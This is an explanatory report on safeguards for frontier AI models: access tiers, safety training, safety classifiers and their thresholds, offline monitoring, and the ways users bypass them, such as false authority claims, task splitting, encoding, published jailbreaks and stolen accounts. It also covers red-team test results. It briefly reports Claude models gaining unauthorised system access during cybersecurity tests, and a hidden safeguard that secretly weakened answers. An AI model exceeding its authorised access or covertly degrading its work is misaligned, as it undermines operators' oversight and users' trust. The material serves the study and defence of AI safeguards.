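# How Users Get Around the Safeguards of Released AI Models, and Why Developers Sometimes Suspend Access

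## What restrictions a released model carries

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop them and sell access to them. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model replies with text, computer code or images. The knowledge that lets a model explain a chemical reaction to a student or find a flaw in a company's website could also help someone make a poison or break into that website. Developers therefore release their most capable models with safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training, filters, monitoring and limits on who has access.

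Some users get past a model's safeguards. A developer that learns of this may fix the weakness while the model stays in service, or it may suspend access by withdrawing the model, or one of its features, from some or all users. Anthropic suspended access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026 after the US government placed export controls on them, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

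### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer can only suspend a model it still controls. A hosted model runs on computers that belong to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the user never holds a copy. Every request goes to those computers, so the operator can inspect it, refuse it, or cut off the account that sent it. The developer's rules can apply even when another company hosts the model. Anthropic, for instance, applies its policies on storing and reviewing conversations with its most capable models on every cloud platform that offers them.

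Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its files contain its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The developer can stop distributing the files but cannot recall copies already made, and it does not see what people type into them. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to add filters. Any refusals the developer trained into the model come with the files, but they are fragile. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to train these refusals away.

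### Which uses developers restrict

The restrictions that matter most here concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual images of real people.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from helping with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), sabotage of power or water systems, data theft, and much else. It aims to allow everyday security work, such as installing updates, fixing known flaws, and reading logs after an incident.

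Restrictions on biology and chemistry have changed within months. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted most requests in both sciences, partly because its newest models had become better at real laboratory problems. One test asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The new models outperformed specialized protein software, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company conceded that the restriction was too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

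Sexual images of real people are a problem for models that create or edit pictures. The user needs no expertise, and the harm to the person shown begins with the picture itself, whereas a cyberattack or a weapon requires further steps after the model answers.

Much of what a developer might want to restrict in security and science is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A company scans its own software for flaws to fix them, but an attacker could use the same list of flaws to break in. Blocking the whole subject would also prevent defenders from using the model for this work. Anthropic holds that for the riskier kinds of security work, whether a use is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authority, and a prompt seldom contains reliable evidence of either.

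### The four layers

Anthropic describes its safeguards as access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Other developers use much the same set under other names. To see how these safeguards work together, suppose a programmer at a hospital asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in the hospital's appointment software.

Access controls determine whether the request reaches a model, and which one. A developer may check identities, exclude some countries, release a new model to a few partners before the public, or offer a less restricted version to people it has vetted. The hospital's programmer needs only an ordinary account to ask Fable 5 the question. A security team whose legitimate work is blocked can apply for more access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers, each relaxing the cybersecurity safeguards on certain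 models a little further.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems, and building the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
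| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

An individual applicant must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want the Red Team tier must also attest to background checks and to control over the devices their staff use, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic until it fails) and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Vetting happens only once, so this layer may not stop somebody who later logs in with an approved user's password.

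The second layer is in the model itself. Initial training on very large amounts of data gives a model broad abilities, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse requests consistently. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and refusals. People, or another AI system following written principles, also compare alternative answers, and developers train the model to favor the kind they prefer. The model should then refuse to write ransomware but still help the hospital's programmer, whose request is benign.

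The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this training changes how a model responds but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a request in an unfamiliar form may still draw out the forbidden answer. If developers train the model more strictly, it may start to refuse ordinary medical questions. They can instead try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the same texts on pathogens also support vaccine research. A model may still work out the missing information from harmless material, or the user may supply it in the prompt.

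Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Because they sit outside the main model, a developer can retrain them without retraining the model. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band known as the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The hospital programmer's question could well fall within this margin. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice of the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 is used because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions at launch involved no switch. The classifiers also look for distillation, the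 large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. Developers in general can also respond more harshly, for example by ending a session or by referring a case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, the police.

The last layer operates after the model has answered. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review stored conversations for signs of misuse that a single exchange wouldn't reveal. If the hospital programmer's account went on to ask about flaws in the software of forty other hospitals, each request might look as innocent as the first, but the series would look odd. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer passwords are hard to detect without a record of normal use. For these reasons, starting with Fable 5, Anthropic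 required that conversations be kept for 30 days.

Many businesses objected, particularly banks and other regulated firms that had been buying the service on the condition that the developer store nothing. Anthropic plans to let these customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, where automated systems will scan them and any warnings will go to the customer's staff. Until that is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 with no retention. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this leaves a gap in the review of those accounts, which the company has accepted to keep customers who could not otherwise use the model.

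Developers stack these layers, an approach called defence in depth, because none of them is reliable alone. If two layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, independently of each other, only about one in a hundred would get past both. Real layers are unlikely to be so independent, since a disguise that works on the model may also work on the classifier, and more requests would then get through. But the layers do work differently. A classifier has to decide within moments on little evidence, while later review is slower but can draw on weeks of evidence. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every bypass, but says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

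### Bypasses and jailbreaks

A bypass is any way of getting prohibited help from a model despite its safeguards. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through the user's prompts. Suppose a school's tutoring model explains methods to pupils but gives full solutions only to teachers. A pupil who logs in with a teacher's password has bypassed the safeguard but has not jailbroken the model, because the model is right to give solutions to someone who appears to be a teacher. Getting the solutions from a pupil's account by wording the request a certain way would be a jailbreak.

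Jailbreaks differ a good deal in how much they open up, and Anthropic sorts them roughly as follows.

- A minor jailbreak gets only as far as the safety margin, or a little way into ambiguous requests. Suppose the school also blocks worked examples from old textbooks, just to be careful. A pupil who obtains one has beaten the filter and gained nothing that the school was really trying to withhold.
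- A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. The pupil's trick produces finished answers to long-division exercises and fails on everything else.
- A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unblocks most prohibited requests in a whole field. The trick now works for any mathematics homework, and the pupil can pass it round the class.

These categories describe how much a jailbreak unblocks, so a narrow one may still be serious if the one thing it unblocks is dangerous enough. A minor one may embarrass the developer without putting anyone at risk.

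Some so-called jailbreaks hardly concern developers. A common example is getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's conversation. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its own system prompts. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers also do not cover cheating in video games or automated purchasing, although separate classifiers block some activities outside their scope. Anthropic is also fairly relaxed about software flaws that other widely available models can find, since an attacker gains little from a result available elsewhere.

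In all these cases a person sets out to defeat a safeguard. A model may also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The Frontier Model Forum treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks, though some of the same tools, such as classifiers, can monitor for both. Misalignment, which is not covered here, calls for further measures, such as limits on which files and networks a model can reach, and raises questions about how the model came to act as it did.

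### One model, two products

Because most of the safeguards lie outside the model, a developer can sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The two share one underlying model and cost the same, but Mythos 5 came with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to offer selected life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

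For most purposes, a customer would not notice whether Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was answering. Anthropic described their performance as effectively the same in sessions where no classifier intervened. On tests of hacking ability, however, their results differed completely, and Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers blocking requests. Those tests did not include any attempt to evade the safeguards, so they measured only what happens when a user asks directly and accepts a refusal.

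The arrangement remained in place after the events of June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the current pair as a single model, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply and pass verification. The benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for an ordinary user. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

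Anthropic maintains that, because of its safeguards, Fable 5 gives the public no unique ability to attack computer systems. This is true only as long as the safeguards work. The model every Fable user talks to still has the ability, and a sufficiently broad bypass would give a member of the public much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

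## How safety classifiers decide what to block

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, so the difference between them depends heavily on the classifiers that screen Fable's traffic. A classifier reads text from a conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses the score at which the system blocks the conversation.

Anthropic has published two generations of the design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first, built mainly to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that needs less computation and is harder to bypass. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers follow the later design.

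### From written rules to training examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and Anthropic uses other models to write most of them. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow or restrict. Their rules on chemical weapons allowed content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but restricted content such as help with acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers found the list of allowed content essential for keeping the classifier from refusing too much.

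A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifier would learn to recognise disguised versions of the same request. They also used a model to generate new attacks and added harmless conversations collected from contractors. They then trained a language model on all of this data.

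With this method, a developer can change its policy by editing the rules and repeating the later steps. Anthropic did this for its August 2026 biology update. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The announcement reports the 85% fall in blocks but gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

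For cybersecurity, Anthropic began with a set of prohibited exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable 5, adds that the company weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model takes many steps on its own, because it thinks widespread abuse would happen through such tasks.

### What the classifier reads

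The first design used two classifiers, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the model's answer without access to the prompt. A user could exploit this separation by scattering a harmful question through a long, otherwise innocent text, or by having the model use code words so that its answer seemed to be about something else. Cunningham and colleagues found that both methods worked, although they also tended to make the model's answers worse.

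The researchers therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. In their tests, the new classifier halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost about 50% more to run because a fairly capable model now had to read everything.

They reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

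The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore doesn't lead to a refusal, so the developer can make the probe sensitive even though it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. The two also tend to make different mistakes, so using both catches more than either alone.

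### Score and threshold

Users see an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier has to score the answer before it is finished. It produces a new score after each token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

This makes training harder, because the label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange but the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since half the examples containing it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so the score can stay low through the opening and rise when the conversation turns to nerve agents. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word would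 not get a whole answer flagged.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A score of zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. In a hypothetical example, if the probe gives 3 and the second classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−1) = 1.2. With that score, the exchange would be blocked if the developer had set the threshold at 1 and allowed if the developer had set it at 2.

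Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, they allowed the classifiers to raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most half a percentage point. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits.

### Error rates and computing cost

An early prototype of the classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. In an automated test, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was larger for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemistry students.

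The final version of the newer design refused 0.05% of requests during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic says the design needs roughly 1% more computing and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's.

That comparison somewhat overstates the new design's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own build of the older design, which had stricter limits on false positives and refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new design's refusal rate was about a third lower than that. The reduction in computation was much larger.

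| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer read separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These figures don't apply to Fable 5, because they describe classifiers for a narrow set of weapons topics, while Fable 5's classifiers cover most of biology and much of security work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports only that Fable 5's safeguards at launch triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests.

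However, Fable 5's classifiers rarely missed open attempts at hacking. In an Anthropic test, the model tried to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, so a model may complete part of a long task before it is blocked. Nobody in this test tried to hide what they were doing, so public trials with determined attackers give a better idea of how well classifiers handle attempts to evade them.

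### What follows a block

The first classifiers stopped the current answer. With Fable 5, the result depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic's own apps switch to the weaker model automatically. Software companies that connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal labeled with a category, unless they have set up another model to answer instead.

The replacement model depends on the subject. By August 2026, flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable 5 in biology. Flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has a similar two-stage check and also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

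A fallback makes false positives less disruptive, because someone who asks an innocent question about a virus still gets an answer, probably a good one. False positives can disrupt automated tasks more. On one test of computer use, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request. The treatment shown here is what Anthropic described when the model returned in July 2026.

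| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing spyware; hijacking the systems that route internet traffic | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's network to test it; writing an exploit | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
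| Benign use | Debugging code; taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some acts that also have legitimate uses. Security teams, for instance, regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks help with it because attackers gain much more from it than defenders do.

Searching for a software flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and high-risk otherwise. A hospital programmer who asks Fable 5 to check the appointment software for flaws could be making either kind of request, and nobody knows which until the search is over. Some high-risk searches also become low-risk as other models improve, so a classifier trained in June may be too strict by September.

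In September 2026 Anthropic largely removed this difficulty. It announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the new version would be allowed to search for flaws, while requests to write exploits, break into networks for testing or scan finished programs without their source code would still go to an Opus model. The company expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that expected drop came from permitting more requests, so not all of it reflects better accuracy.

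### The safety margin

The low-risk category overlaps heavily with the safety margin, which also includes some plainly benign requests. The wider the margin, the more clearly safe a request must look before the classifier allows it.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a wider margin blocks for each harmful one it catches. This hypothetical example compares two classifier settings for a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

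| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 99,990 | 299,970 |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests a day than the narrow one, but it also blocks 199,980 more harmless ones, or about 22,000 for each additional harmful request caught. Even with the narrow margin, only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate blocks a very large number of them.

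Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a missed request could lead to. Blocking 22,000 people to stop a request for weak malicious code that is already on the internet would be absurd, but it may be sensible if the request would help someone make a biological weapon. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

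Anthropic made Fable 5's margin larger than in any previous launch because it wanted to release the model's other abilities soon, before its classifiers were precise enough for a smaller one. It said the alternative in biology was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The larger margin meant that the classifiers blocked more harmless requests, and Anthropic said at the time that it expected users to find this frustrating. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

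A developer can narrow the margin by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says its recent updates take the second approach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Progress has not been steady. A classifier that Anthropic added in late June, after a report from Amazon, flagged more harmless coding work.

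### Restrictions users were not told about

The blocks described so far are visible to the user. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it also had a hidden restriction on work that could help build competing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or systems for training large models.

Some of Fable 5's safeguards would make its own answers less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. It has since rewritten the paragraph, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original on his blog. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky systems faster, without equally good safeguards.

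Researchers objected within hours, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research, so the policy would widen its lead without stopping the frontier from advancing.

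Within two days, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust, and so takes longer to build, because people can probe it to learn where it triggers, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. The company had chosen the hidden version to ship quickly, "and that was the wrong tradeoff". It apologised and said users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

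The technical argument for hiding safeguards is reasonable, since every visible block gives an attacker information. But the few false positives would have been unusually harmful. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best effort and build on it, whereas one whose request is openly blocked can rephrase it, complain or use another model. It is also hard for anyone outside the company to check how often hidden safeguards make mistakes.

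Flagged requests for frontier AI development now go to an Opus model with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests do, and direct customers receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely.

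## How users get past the restrictions, and how much effort it takes

Nobody in Anthropic's Chrome test tried to get around the classifiers. People who do try can get prohibited help in several ways. Some take minutes, while others take experts many hours, depending on the model and the subject.

### Kinds of bypass

A user may disguise the purpose of a request. Somebody with no connection to the hospital could ask Fable 5 for the same list of software flaws as the hospital's programmer does, and claim to have permission to test the software.

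A user may also change the form of a request, for example by translating it, encoding it or setting it in a story. This works when the model can interpret the unusual form but the safeguards fail to recognise the content as dangerous.

Another approach is to split a large task into requests that look harmless one at a time, and to put the pieces together afterwards.

Other users bypass the restrictions without a jailbreak, by evading the access rules. They register under a false identity, buy an account from a reseller or log in with a stolen password.

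Criminals often get past the restrictions with the simpler methods. In August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompts that hackers had accidentally exposed online, taken from computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. The study reports no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate evasion. Most of the time, the researchers wrote in a passage quoted by IT Brew, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied. Other hackers split their projects across sessions and files so that no single request appeared harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*.

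A classifier that reads one conversation at a time has difficulty catching the second group. OpenAI has tried to reduce this weakness in GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, and its *Path to Astra* describes work on safeguards that analyze several conversations together.

### Why bypasses persist

Developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and improving it at one can make it worse at the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports biology test results for several generations of models. The results describe the models' own behaviour, without the classifiers around them.

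| Model | Safe response to severe-risk requests | Safe response to dual-use requests | No wrongful refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was much safer than GPT-5.2, but it refused about 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.5 regained most of the lost helpfulness and was nearly as safe on the severe requests, so better training can reduce the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. With GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, but unsafe responses to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI acknowledges a slight regression in safety.

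Safety training also covers far fewer situations than general training. A model learns to read many languages, file formats and writing styles from an enormous body of text, but developers cannot produce examples of refusal for every form a dangerous request might take. They concentrate on the subjects that worry them most. Xander Davies leads a team that tests safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he explained that a model may look very robust in its system card, yet people on Twitter soon post toxic output from it because companies have strengthened its safeguards against only a subset of requests. His team needs about ten minutes to jailbreak a model on requests that are less well protected against.

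Dual-use requests are also hard to screen, because an attacker and a legitimate user may send the same words. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran into this problem when it wrote harmful requests to test safeguards for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It wanted technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and had two outside specialists rate each one. The specialists largely agreed about biology, nuclear materials and cybersecurity. Their ratings were more mixed for chemistry and explosives, because the procedures and materials overlap with those used in teaching, industry and safety work. If specialists disagree after studying a request, a classifier that has to decide within moments will also get some requests wrong.

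Finally, attackers can try again. The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results for November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. This rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants had any success.

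If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about six messages at the higher rate and about 230 at the lower one. Real attempts are not independent. An idea that has failed will probably fail again, and the developer may notice the failures and close the account, but an attacker can also learn from a refusal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a Cisco test of 15 closed models in which single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.9% to 88.3%. The models also ranked differently, so a buyer who compares only single-prompt results may choose the wrong model.

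### Who gets past safeguards

Hobbyists bypass safeguards for amusement or reputation, and many publish their methods. It is hard to say how much they matter, because people post successes more readily than failures, and an embarrassing answer makes a better post than a dangerous one. Their work is still useful to others. FAR.AI took many of the techniques for its tests from forums, chat servers and code repositories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results, estimates that some of these techniques can be found in about fifteen minutes of searching.

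Researchers provide the best evidence of how hard the restrictions are to bypass, because they record how many attempts they made and how they judged success. They know less about how often people use a bypass to do harm.

The recovered logs are unusually good evidence of how criminals use AI models, because they show what people typed when they didn't expect anyone else to read it. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs included hackers of all skill levels, who used mostly closed models to develop attacks and look for software flaws. But the logs come only from hackers careless enough to expose their own files. More careful criminals may use more elaborate methods, which these logs would miss.

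The most detailed account of an armed group's AI use concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both main factions used AI to plan operations, work on weapons and explosives, and review past attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

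Each faction had a specialist unit that put questions to the models and passed the answers up to commanders, while most ordinary fighters could not use the tools. Operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. ASIS International reports that the trainers also supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting round restrictions.

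According to the interviewees, the models sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks. Trained users then tried to work around the refusal, asked the outside trainers for help, or switched accounts if a company had blocked the one they were using. They combined jailbreaks with evasion of the access rules, and they had support that a lone user lacks.

This is serious evidence that an armed group got past safeguards, but it consists of former members' recollections. Few fighters had access, so some former members may have repeated what they had heard. Some of the requests they described were for general or dual-use information. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would work on the latest models, and she did not claim that AI made otherwise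 impossible attacks possible.

Some independent evidence supports the more general claim that extremists share these skills. DW cites two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who watched supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups exchange prompts on messaging channels and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Their observations are evidence of interest and cooperation, but not of what the participants achieved.

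Public evidence about states' use of these models comes largely from developers, which have reported detecting state-linked hacking campaigns on their own services. Outsiders usually cannot check the underlying records, and a state that avoided detection would not appear in them.

### A jailbreak that took fifteen minutes

In the easiest cases, an attacker may only need to copy something already in circulation. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked directly, the model refused every harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

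The researchers then tried three kinds of attack, none of which required expertise in machine learning. Each kind succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every field.

| Attack, in general terms | Overall success | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that somebody had posted online for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
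| Interference with the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The published jailbreak worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had either not tried to fix that weakness or had tried and failed. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could still add filters, but the jailbreak will keep working on copies that other people have downloaded. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the most capable models. Because the model is less capable, jailbreaking it gives an attacker less than an equally reliable jailbreak of the best hosted model would.

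### FAR.AI's comparison of hosted models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a larger test of hosted models, in which Timm and colleagues applied the same attacks to Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The test covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each field. Half asked for specific technical information that is dangerous in itself, and half were less technical but made the harmful intention plain. FAR.AI drafted many of them with a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed.

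The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, without tailoring them to any particular model or field.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in rounds:

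- Each variant first faced eight requests in each field. It went on to the next round in a field only if it succeeded on at least half of them.
- The survivors faced 24 new requests in that field, again with a pass mark of one half.
- Those that passed faced all 72. The researchers called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content. To test the graders, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, and the graders' labels matched theirs on 89%. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published totals are more likely too low than too high.

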